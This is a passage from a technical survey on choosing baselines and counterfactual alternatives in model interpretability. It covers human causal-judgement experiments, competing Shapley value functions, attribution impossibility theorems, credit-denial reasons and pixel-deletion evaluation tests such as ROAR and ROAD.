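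The first prediction fits the pen example. Nobody had tested the second, so Icard and colleagues ran two online experiments with 480 recruits each. In one story, Suzy and Billy both enter a room with a motion detector. Depending on the version, the detector goes off when two people are in the room or when at least one is, and Billy either is or isn't supposed to be there. Each participant read one version of one of four stories and rated the causal claim from 1 to 7. The second experiment used unusual events instead of broken rules. After excluding people who misunderstood the stories, the researchers analysed 426 responses in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

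| Average agreement that the factor caused the outcome | Both factors needed | Either factor enough |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Followed the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Statistically unusual | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Statistically ordinary | 4.58 | 4.67 |

The effect of abnormality reversed in both experiments. Blame can't easily explain this, because Billy's rule-breaking made him seem less of a cause when either person alone was enough to cause the outcome. But the experiments don't show that people sample alternatives in their heads, and they only tested factors that were either present or absent.

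A theory that matches people's causal judgements in one set of stories may not match them in others. *Following the FAD* presents evidence that the Halpern–Pearl definition and Halpern and Hitchcock's extension of it both fail to match people's judgements in several variations on a simple scenario. It recommends repairing the extension with the idea that ordinary causal claims express judgements of responsibility. Accounts of this kind have trouble explaining Icard and colleagues' reversal.

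### Alternatives that stay close to what happened

The formula from Icard and colleagues takes no account of whether an imagined alternative resembles the actual case. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, combine resemblance with probability. For each starting condition, their model keeps the actual value with probability s and otherwise draws a value at its usual odds. The chance of imagining the value x is therefore

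s · δ(x) + (1 − s) · Pr(x),

where δ(x) is 1 if x is the actual value and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is how probable x was beforehand. In simple cases, the strength of a cause is its correlation with the effect across the imagined alternatives. The value of s that best fitted their experiments was 0.73.

An experiment tested the model with a game in which a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins with at least two coloured balls. Each urn holds 20 balls. One ball is coloured in the first urn, 10 in the second and 19 in the third. Participants played ten rounds themselves, then saw someone else win and rated from 1 to 9 how far each coloured ball was the reason for the win.

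When the player drew three coloured balls, the middle urn got the highest rating, 6.52, while the first got 5.52 and the third 5.12. In many of the imagined rounds, the first urn gives a black ball and the third a coloured one, so the middle urn decides the result. In another version, the player drew a black ball from the third urn and still won. The first urn then got 7.65 and the middle one 6.36. These averages come from 191 and 197 people who understood the odds, and the pattern was the same when those who didn't were included.

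The urns were identical in both versions. If people imagined alternatives using only the usual odds, the black ball the player actually drew would make no difference, and the middle urn should have ranked highest both times. The reversal makes sense if people tend to keep that black ball in the rounds they imagine, because the player then needs a coloured ball from each of the other two urns, and the first urn is the least likely to give one.

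A smaller experiment with 37 participants counts against the formula based on necessity and sufficiency. The player drew coloured balls from four urns and needed only three, so no single draw was necessary. In that case the formula gives more credit to the more likely draws, but participants gave more to the unlikely ones, by 6.45 to 5.35.

Quillien and Lucas don't discuss ablation, but their parameter s suggests a scale for it. At s = 0, an activation takes each value as often as it occurs across inputs, as in resample ablation, and at s = 1 it never changes. In the toy network, where a is 3 but could as easily have been 1, setting s to 0.73 would leave a at 3 in 86.5% of draws and change it to 1 in the rest. It would never change a to 2.999, because a higher s makes a keep its actual value more often rather than take a value near it. The comparison is incomplete because their model also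 varies the other starting conditions, whereas a researcher who resamples one activation usually keeps the input fixed.

### Whether any replacement value is a default

Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish several ideas that people confuse. A default is what we assume without further information. Something is typical if it is characteristic of its kind, as flying is of birds. "Normal" can mean close to the statistical average or the most common value, but it can also mean following a rule or functioning properly, as a healthy heart does.

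An average activation is by definition normal in one of these senses. But in the toy network the average is 2, which never occurs, so nobody would expect a particular input to produce it or call it characteristic. A value from an ordinary input is more normal because it is typical by itself, though it may still be very unusual in combination with the rest of the current run.

Zero is a default only for a component that is usually inactive. If a head's output is always near 5, setting it to zero is like removing the oxygen from the air around a lit match. The match goes out, but people treat oxygen as a background condition because they expect it to be there. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that this judgement changes in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen. Similarly, if a head normally outputs zero but outputs 5 on one sentence, zero ablation restores its normal state.

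Covert and colleagues describe methods that replace input features with "neutral values", such as a blank pixel in an image of a handwritten digit. Blank seems a natural default because it is the most common value for most pixels. Filling the gap at the top of a four produces a nine, which is a normal digit, but ranking pixels one at a time would count this as a move towards the less normal. The ranking has to cover whole images to include the nine, the alternative that explains why the network classified the image as a four. The cardholder's home country, which replaced the foreign country in the credit card example, is a better candidate for a default because a bank would assume it if it knew nothing else about the transaction.

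Rules about what should happen influence people's causal judgements, but this has no obvious counterpart inside a network, where such rules are mostly missing. Nobody has decided what a particular attention head ought to output, so researchers can only use frequencies to judge what is normal.

The experiments on people provide evidence about which of many true contrasts people will accept as an explanation. Participants knew the rules of each game or story, and their ratings changed with norms even when the effect depended on its causes in exactly the same way. The experiments can't show what a network computes, because the outputs of a forward pass don't depend on people's judgements.

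The experiments may still point to a reason that researchers share with other people. Quillien and Lucas follow a common view that people single out causes to find those that would have the same effect in other circumstances. A researcher who wants to predict what an attention head will do on new inputs has the same aim, and so has a reason to prefer alternatives that occur often. But a researcher investigating a single rare failure may need an alternative that hardly ever occurs.

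## What the Shapley axioms settle and what they leave to the baseline

Another approach to explanation is to write down rules for dividing credit and see which methods obey them. The best-known rules lead to the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing a team's earnings among its members. In a model, the input features correspond to the members and the output to the earnings. The rules allow exactly one division of the output, but only after someone has decided what the model would return with some features absent.

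### From four axioms to one formula

A value function v gives the earnings of every possible group of members, or coalition. Suppose Ann earns 4 if she works alone, Ben earns 2 if he works alone, and together they earn 10. How much of the 10 should each of them get? The Shapley value is the only answer that satisfies four axioms, which *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) lists for model explanation:

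- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to what the whole team earns, minus whatever comes in when nobody works.
- **Symmetry.** Two members who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- **Dummy.** A member who never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Linearity.** If the team plays two games and adds up the earnings, each member's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

We can derive the answer by splitting the earnings into three bonuses. Ann brings a bonus of 4, Ben brings one of 2, and the remaining 4 is a joint bonus that they earn only when both work. Ben adds nothing to Ann's bonus, so by Dummy and Efficiency she gets all of it, and he likewise gets all of his. They play identical roles in the joint bonus, so by Symmetry and Efficiency they get 2 each. Linearity lets us add these up, which gives Ann 6 and Ben 4.

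The same argument works for any number of members. Let b(T) be the bonus that needs every member of the coalition T, which is v(T) minus v(∅) and minus the bonuses of all the smaller coalitions inside T. Member i's share is then

φ_i = Σ b(T) / |T|, summed over every coalition T that contains i.

There is only one way to split v into bonuses, and the axioms determine how to share each bonus, so no other division satisfies all four. An equivalent method is to let the members arrive in every possible order and average what each one adds on arrival. Ann adds 4 if she comes first and 8 if she comes second, and the average is again 6. For n members, the formula is

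φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every coalition S without i.

Both formulas start from the value function v. An employer can find out what Ann earns alone by sending Ben home, but a trained network has no output for half an input, so the researcher has to invent one. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, say that the variety of value functions in use makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley methods.

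### Four meanings of absence

Most of the dispute concerns four value functions. In the table, x is the input being explained, S is the set of features that count as present, and X is a random input.

| Version | v(S) | Source of the missing values |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | f(x_S, r) | One reference input r |
| Interventional, or marginal | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] | Random inputs, whatever the present features are |
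| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | Random inputs that share the present features |
| Causal | E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)] | What the other features would be if somebody set the present ones in the outside world |

A model with a copied feature shows how they differ. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and are 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the other half. The model returns x₁ and never uses x₂. On the input being explained, both features are 1, so the output is 1.

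| Version | v with neither | v with x₁ only | v with x₂ only | v with both | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms for its own value function. The rows differ because each one rests on a different supposition.

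A baseline of (0, 0) treats the absent features as if they had been 0. A baseline of (1, 1) leaves them at 1, their actual value, so there is nothing to explain. The interventional version replaces the absent features with those of a random case and keeps the present ones. When one feature is present, half of these replacements create an input such as (1, 0), which never occurs naturally.

The conditional version uses the output we would expect if all we knew was that x₂ is 1, without supposing that anyone changed anything. Since x₂ is a copy of x₁, we would infer that x₁ is also 1 and expect an output of 1. This is why x₂ gets credit even though the model never uses it, and why conditional values resemble backtracking.

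In the causal version, the credits depend on why the two features are equal. If x₁ produces x₂, or something else produces both, then setting x₂ in the world does not change x₁, so x₁ gets 1/2 and x₂ gets 0. If x₂ produces x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal 1, so each feature gets 1/4.

### The case for interventional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the copied feature to argue against conditional values. They want to explain an algorithm, and the causes of its output are the numbers fed into it. An applicant's real income and spending may be closely linked, but a programmer can change the income figure on the form without changing the spending figure. In Pearl's terms, this is an intervention on the model's inputs. It doesn't change the joint distribution of the other inputs, which leads to the interventional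 formula. The researcher doesn't need to know how income and spending affect each other in the world.

The argument mattered in practice because of SHAP, a widely used explanation method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. Their theory defined a feature's absence by conditional expectations, but these are hard to compute, so their software approximated them with the interventional formula. Janzing and colleagues think this approximation is itself the right definition, and they wrote partly to stop others from trying to improve the software by bringing it closer to the theory.

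Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional values for a related reason. The Dummy axiom guarantees that a feature gets no credit if it never changes v, but people want that guarantee for features that never change the model's output. With conditional values, a feature can change v without ever changing the output. A fairness auditor could therefore see credit go to a protected characteristic and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

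Sundararajan and Najmi also found this problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model ignored seven of its ten features, yet conditional values gave credit to those seven. Rare values caused another problem. If no other patient has exactly the same blood pressure, learning the blood pressure identifies the patient and therefore the output. When this is true of every feature, whichever is added first gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same amount. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received equal credit. Averaging over patients with similar values helps, but the credits then depend on how similar the values must be.

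Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline and prove a uniqueness theorem that refers to the model itself. The theorem adds two requirements to the usual ones: credit must not depend on units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, and if raising a feature can never lower the output, raising it must not lower the feature's credit. However, the theorem takes the baseline as given.

Even with the same baseline, two methods can divide a model's output differently among its features. Integrated Gradients moves all the features from the baseline to their actual values together and adds up each one's effect along the way, while Shapley's method switches them one at a time. For a model that returns (x₁ + x₂)³, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 1), Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi show that Integrated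 Gradients is also the only method that satisfies its own list of axioms. Those axioms require credit to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero.

Janzing and colleagues tested their position on linear models, including some they trained on smartphone sensor data. They compared each feature's credit with its coefficient times its distance from the average, and interventional values came much closer than conditional ones. But in a linear model, that product is exactly the interventional value. The experiment measures how far conditional values depart from interventional ones, so it supports interventional values only if you already accept that product as the correct credit.

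### The case for staying close to the data

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) defends conditional values. Computing interventional values involves combining features from different inputs, such as some pixels from one handwritten digit and the rest from another. The results usually lie off the data manifold, the part of input space where natural inputs lie.

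Two models that agree on every input that occurs can therefore get different explanations. If the copied-feature model returns x₂ instead of x₁, its output on those inputs is the same, but the interventional credits for x₁ and x₂ change from 1/2 and 0 to 0 and 1/2. The conditional credits stay at 1/4 each.

Frye and colleagues showed that this makes it possible to hide a bias. They trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. The new network's interventional credit for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, but the conditional credits of the two networks were similar.

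The zero may be accurate about which inputs the new network uses. But if other features reveal a person's sex, a network can treat men and women differently without using the entry for sex. An auditor who wants to know whether predictions carry information about sex therefore needs the conditional answer, while the interventional answer is the one for an engineer who wants to know what editing that one entry would do.

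Another experiment by Frye and colleagues used artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of cases, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector classified every case correctly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features got the most credit. About a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong with very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

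The interventional method failed because it mixed features from cases where the hidden value was 0 with features from cases where it was 1. These mixtures look like outliers, so the method created the abnormality it was supposed to explain. This is strong evidence against using interventional values to explain why a case breaks a pattern. It is weaker evidence on other questions, because the relationships between features defined the correct answer here, just as a linear model's coefficients defined it for Janzing and colleagues.

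Conditional values can also reveal more about the data than about the model. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from ten yes-or-no features whether people had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original forest. This agreement is useful for studying drug use, but anyone who wants to repair the original forest needs to know which features it uses.

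*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a tension between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data", a distinction taken from a 2020 paper by Hugh Chen and colleagues. In the copied-feature example, credits of 1/2 and 0 are true to the model, and credits of 1/4 and 1/4 are true to the data.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that applies the axioms to the model and the data distribution together. A feature is then guaranteed no credit only if neither the output nor the probability of the input depends on it. The copied feature doesn't meet this condition, because changing x₂ alone turns a common input into an impossible one. One value function that fits these axioms multiplies the output by the input's probability. With a baseline of (0, 0), v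 is 1/2 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so each feature gets 1/4. Impossible inputs no longer affect the result, but the credits now divide the product of output and probability, which is harder to interpret than the output alone.

### Causes outside the model

In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Tom Heskes and colleagues accept that interventions are the right way to define absence, but they want to intervene on the real features rather than only on the model's inputs. They point out that "interventional" values leave out the causal relationships between the real features, and they call values "causal" only if they include those relationships. Suppose a lender's model uses income but not education, and education raises income. Education gets no credit under interventional values but some under causal values, because a person with more education would probably have had a higher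 income and a better score.

The related method in *Asymmetric Shapley values* averages only over orders in which known causes arrive before their effects. If x₂ produces x₁ in the copied-feature example, x₂ always arrives first and gets the whole 1/2, even though the model never reads it. In this case x₁ and x₂ add the same amounts to every coalition but get different shares, so the method breaks Symmetry, one of the axioms that made the original formula unique.

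Both methods require a causal diagram of the features, and a wrong diagram gives wrong credits. The diagram is known within a network, but usually not for features such as people's incomes and education.

### Why credit can't predict the effect of a small change

People often use credits to predict what would happen if a feature changed, such as whether a slightly higher income would help a rejected applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that predictions based on credits from a large class of methods can be no better than guessing.

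Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, the method gives each feature the credit it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem also requires two conditions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about.
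2. The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can usually do this.

Suppose two models each take one feature, whose actual value is 0 and whose baseline is 2. Model A's output rises from 0 to 0.5 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to −1 at the baseline. Model B's output falls steadily from 0 to −1. Both models return 0 at the actual value and −1 at the baseline, so a complete method must give the feature a credit of 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's, and a reader who sees only the credit can't tell which model it came from.

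The general proof follows the same plan. Whatever the model's behaviour near the actual input, changing the model farther from that input can give the credit any desired value. So for any test based on the credits, the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present and the worst-case chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

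A worst case over all possible models might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used credits to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

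The theorem doesn't cover conditional values when features are correlated. The copied-feature model is x₁ plus zero times x₂, so a linear method would have to give x₂ no credit, but conditional values give it some. Conditional values can still fail. A model with one feature has no other features to condition on, so its conditional and interventional values are identical, and both fail on models like A and B.

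The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Some methods are both complete and linear, and the problem arises from using their credits to answer a question about nearby changes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result, for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes giving credit to groups instead. In the two-copy example, treating the copies as one feature does remove the disagreement between interventional and conditional values, since both give the pair 1/2.

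Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether an X-ray classifier is sensitive to small changes in ten watermark pixels. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms. An ablation with a stated replacement value is also a direct query. It measures the effect of one alternative, whereas a Shapley value combines the effects of many alternatives into a number that may not match the effect of any of them.

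### Cost, wording and confidence

Computing time also affects which version people use. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved that fixed-baseline and interventional values for decision trees and linear regression can be computed in a manageable time, even when the features are correlated, while conditional values for the same models are NP-hard to compute from an ordinary data set. For several kinds of neural network, all the versions are hard to compute, including fixed-baseline values. Speed is a practical reason to prefer interventional values for some models, but it should not affect which question a user asks.

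Lu (2025) argues in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* that both random and conditional replacements can mislead when the features are words. A language model classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To measure the contribution of "plot", the conditional method generates versions of the review that replace it with other words. The model gave "practice is fun but brief" a 51% chance of being negative, compared with 3% for "plot is fun but brief". "Practice" pushed the prediction towards negative, which made "plot" look like a strongly positive word.

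Lu favours replacement words that reveal nothing about the answer, so that each word on its own leaves every label as probable as it was before. Li and Janson similarly try to measure lost information without adding misleading information. However, Lu judged the explanations against a ranking chosen from candidates that language researchers had proposed, so the standard of correctness partly reflects what people expected the model to do.

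None of this shows that the choice matters to people who read the explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight value functions with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed cases with a model's score and an explanation. The explanations shared a layout and differed only in the credit they gave each feature. Across 3,735 reviews, no version reliably made participants' decisions more accurate than showing no explanation.

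Conditional values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation, and a baseline of average values raised them by 49%. Participants found explanations with a baseline of zero especially unclear. The version they rated clearest draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution, which breaks all the correlations in the data. The estimates for accuracy were imprecise, so a modest benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. Still, confidence rose without a matching improvement in decisions, so people's preference for an explanation is poor evidence that its value function is the right one.

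### A reference group as a question

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) offers a way to understand these disagreements. Suppose a moving company uses a model to score job applicants, of whom 50% are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who aren't, and 10% are women who aren't. One model recommends every man, and another recommends only men who are good at lifting. Both recommend a man who is good at lifting, and the table gives his credits.

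| Source of absent values | Model that recommends all men: male / lifting | Model that requires both: male / lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.028 / 0.472 |
| Interventional | 0.10 / 0 | 0.05 / 0.45 |
| All four combinations equally often | 0.50 / 0 | 0.375 / 0.375 |

When the model recommends all men, the conditional version divides the credit for a male applicant's recommendation equally between sex and lifting, which hides the fact that only sex matters. The interventional version gives all the credit to sex, but that credit is only 0.10 because 90% of the applicants are men and would have got the same recommendation. If we compare him only with the women who applied, being male gets a credit of 1.

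Merrick and Taly show that an interventional Shapley value is the average of fixed-baseline values, one for each reference input. In the copied-feature example, x₁ gets a credit of 1 for the half of the references that are (0, 0) and 0 for the half that are (1, 1). The average is 1/2, which no single comparison gives. They recommend reporting the uncertainty in such averages and choosing the reference group to suit the question. A conditional value can't be broken down this way, because the group of comparable inputs changes each time another feature is treated as present.

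On this view, a Shapley value is the answer to a contrastive question, such as "why did this applicant get a recommendation when those applicants didn't?" Here, "those applicants" are the reference group. Norm theory is a guide to which comparisons people will find natural, but the user can choose another group to answer a different question.

A researcher who can simulate every alternative must still choose a baseline. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses Shapley values to work out which of an AI agent's actions earned its reward. The method replays the agent's history with some actions replaced, so it needs a source of replacement actions. Comparing with random actions measures how much better the agent did than chance, and comparing with an older agent's actions measures how much it has improved. Comparing with actions the same agent might typically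 have taken tests whether the particular action it took mattered.

### Two reasons for refusing the same loan

US lenders face this choice when they turn somebody down. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons. Its official commentary describes two ways to select those reasons from a credit scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The commentary also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results.

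The two comparisons can produce different reasons. In this invented example, the pass mark is 150 and the applicant scores 120.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 5 | 70 | 30 |
| Level of debt | 25 | 57 | 32 | 45 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 55 | 50 | −5 | 60 | 5 |
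| Total | 120 | 152 | 32 | 175 | 55 |

The applicant's main problem is debt when compared with people who only just passed, but payment history when compared with all applicants. Because this scoring system only adds up points, each shortfall equals the size of the factor's interventional Shapley value for that reference group. The axioms settle everything here except which group to use.

Comparing a refused applicant with people who only just passed helps explain why they were accepted and the applicant was not, while comparing the applicant with all applicants helps explain why the applicant's score is lower than usual. An applicant who plans to try again will probably care more about the first explanation.

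Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that matches the applicant on everything they can't change, such as age. All the credit then goes to features the applicant has some control over. This gives the applicant useful advice about what to do next, but it could leave out a factor that lowered the score.

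## Experiments that delete parts of the input

Researchers also have to choose a baseline when they test whether an explanation is right. In a deletion test, they remove the features that the explanation ranks highest, run the model on what remains and measure how far its performance falls. Performance should fall steeply if the model relies on those features. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the highest-ranked features first, so the prediction should recover quickly if the ranking is good. Researchers usually repeat these tests at many levels of removal and report the area under the resulting curve.

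### Choosing a fill and a measure

Deleting pixels from an image means replacing them with something else, and recent papers do this differently. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the average value of each colour channel. *FRInGe* (2026) replaces each pixel with an average of the area around it. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which tests explanations of a model that writes text about images, adds pixels to a blank canvas. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses a heavy blur, on the grounds that the altered images stay closer to natural ones. But Covert and colleagues point out that blurring doesn't fully remove a feature.

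The fill can also favour explanations that use the same baseline. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Pascal Sturmfels and colleagues, who found that Integrated Gradients maps change considerably with the baseline colour. The method multiplies each pixel's effect by the difference between the pixel and its baseline. With a black baseline, the black parts of a beetle therefore get no credit, just like the blank pixels in the handwritten four. A deletion test that paints pixels black also misses the effect of those parts. A blurred baseline instead gives little credit to areas of even colour, which blurring hardly alters. A random baseline does not consistently miss the same areas, but the map changes with each draw.

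Researchers also have to decide whether to delete the chosen features or keep only those. For text, comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when the chosen words are deleted, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept. Suppose a model gives the review "superb, excellent and funny" a 95% chance of being positive. It gives 80% for "superb" alone, "excellent" alone or the two together, 70% for "funny" alone, and 95% for "funny" with either of the others. "Superb" explains the prediction better than "funny" by sufficiency, because keeping only "superb" leaves the chance at 80% rather than 70%. "Funny" is better by comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the chance to 80%, while deleting "superb" has no effect if "excellent" remains.

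In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these two measures, and a third that compares predicted with observed changes in the output, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the other two. They don't conclude that any of the three is mistaken. They think that requiring an explanation to "accurately reflect" a model leaves several choices open, which have to be made according to the explanation's purpose.

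### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

Accuracy can also fall steeply because the altered input is unlike the model's training data. The model may fail on a photograph with most of its pixels painted grey even if enough of the picture remains. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. It correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They then trained new networks of the same type on photographs altered in the same way, and these classified 63.53% correctly. So lost information can account for at most about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost.

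Permutation tests on tables have the same weakness. Shuffling one column can pair a height of 190 cm with a weight of 15 kg, and the model has to produce an output for a person who couldn't exist. Giles Hooker, Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou argued in 2021 that such tests can greatly exaggerate the importance of correlated features because they force a model to extrapolate into regions with little or no data. They recommended methods that fit at least one more model.

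### Retraining tests a different model

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues also chose to fit more models. Their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each altered data set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

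"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 explanation methods on three collections of photographs by removing the pixels each method ranked as most important, retraining the network, and measuring how much its accuracy fell. Three popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random ranking and often did worse, although they had seemed to work when the network was not retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy estimates, did far better than random.

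Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test isn't the one that produced the explanations. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the missing pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence that the original network didn't use those pixels. Suppose a data set has three features: a signal plus some noise, the noise minus the signal, and the noise alone. A model subtracts the third feature from the first and recovers the signal exactly. If a researcher sets the third feature to zero, the model can no longer remove the noise, and it makes mistakes. But a new model can subtract the second feature from the first, which gives twice the signal. Accuracy therefore doesn't drop after retraining, even though the original model used the third feature in every prediction.

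Something similar happens in an experiment that Hooker and colleagues offer in support of retraining. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained the signal, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until informative features were removed. They count the first result as an error. However, all 16 features share a common source of noise, and the best linear model uses the 12 uninformative ones to estimate that noise and subtract it. Such a model does rely on those 12 features, and the retrained models show only that the task can be done without them.

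In the comparison with Lewis's small miracles, the weights correspond to the laws of nature. Deleting pixels while keeping the weights shows what happens under the present laws. Retraining, as ROAR does, gives the network a new history and new laws, and the new network may not solve the task the same way. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether an explanation finds the key features of the data set. That is useful for deciding which measurements to collect, but it doesn't explain why a particular model refused someone a loan.

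### When the hole gives away the answer

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that retrained networks can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so the test paints over it in grey, and the retrained network learns to answer from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

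Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the pattern of deleted pixels reveals about an image's class. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and trained a network only on the masks, which record whether each pixel was deleted. With masks from one explanation method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

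Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder for a network to detect. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. Then it adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled-in pixels as exact averages of their neighbours.

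Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods under several versions of the test and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Versions of the test compared | Fixed colour | Estimated from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels first or least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important pixels first or least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
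| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When deleted parts of the input were filled with a fixed colour, one method ranked first or last depending only on the order of deletion. With the better fill, retraining made little difference to the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step. Testing one method then took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour, and the test once again used the original network rather than a retrained one.

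Agreement between tests doesn't show that they are right, since they may share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026) finds that both ROAR and ROAD persistently favour blurry explanations. For ROAD, part of the reason may be that it estimates deleted pixels from their neighbours. This nearly restores scattered pixels, whose neighbours are still there, but a large blob leaves little nearby to restore it from. ROAD could therefore score an explanation that picks out a blob higher even if the network depends heavily on fine detail.

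### Black squares and dropped tokens

Jain and colleagues used the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by how part of an input is deleted rather than by the loss of the information it held. They covered 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs with black squares and tested a ResNet-50 on the results. When they covered a random half of each image, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which the squares slightly resembled. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were covered first, and with a quarter of the image covered, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the original ones.

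A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a token, so a researcher can also delete part of the image by leaving out the tokens for the unwanted patches. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, it mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends the same procedure.

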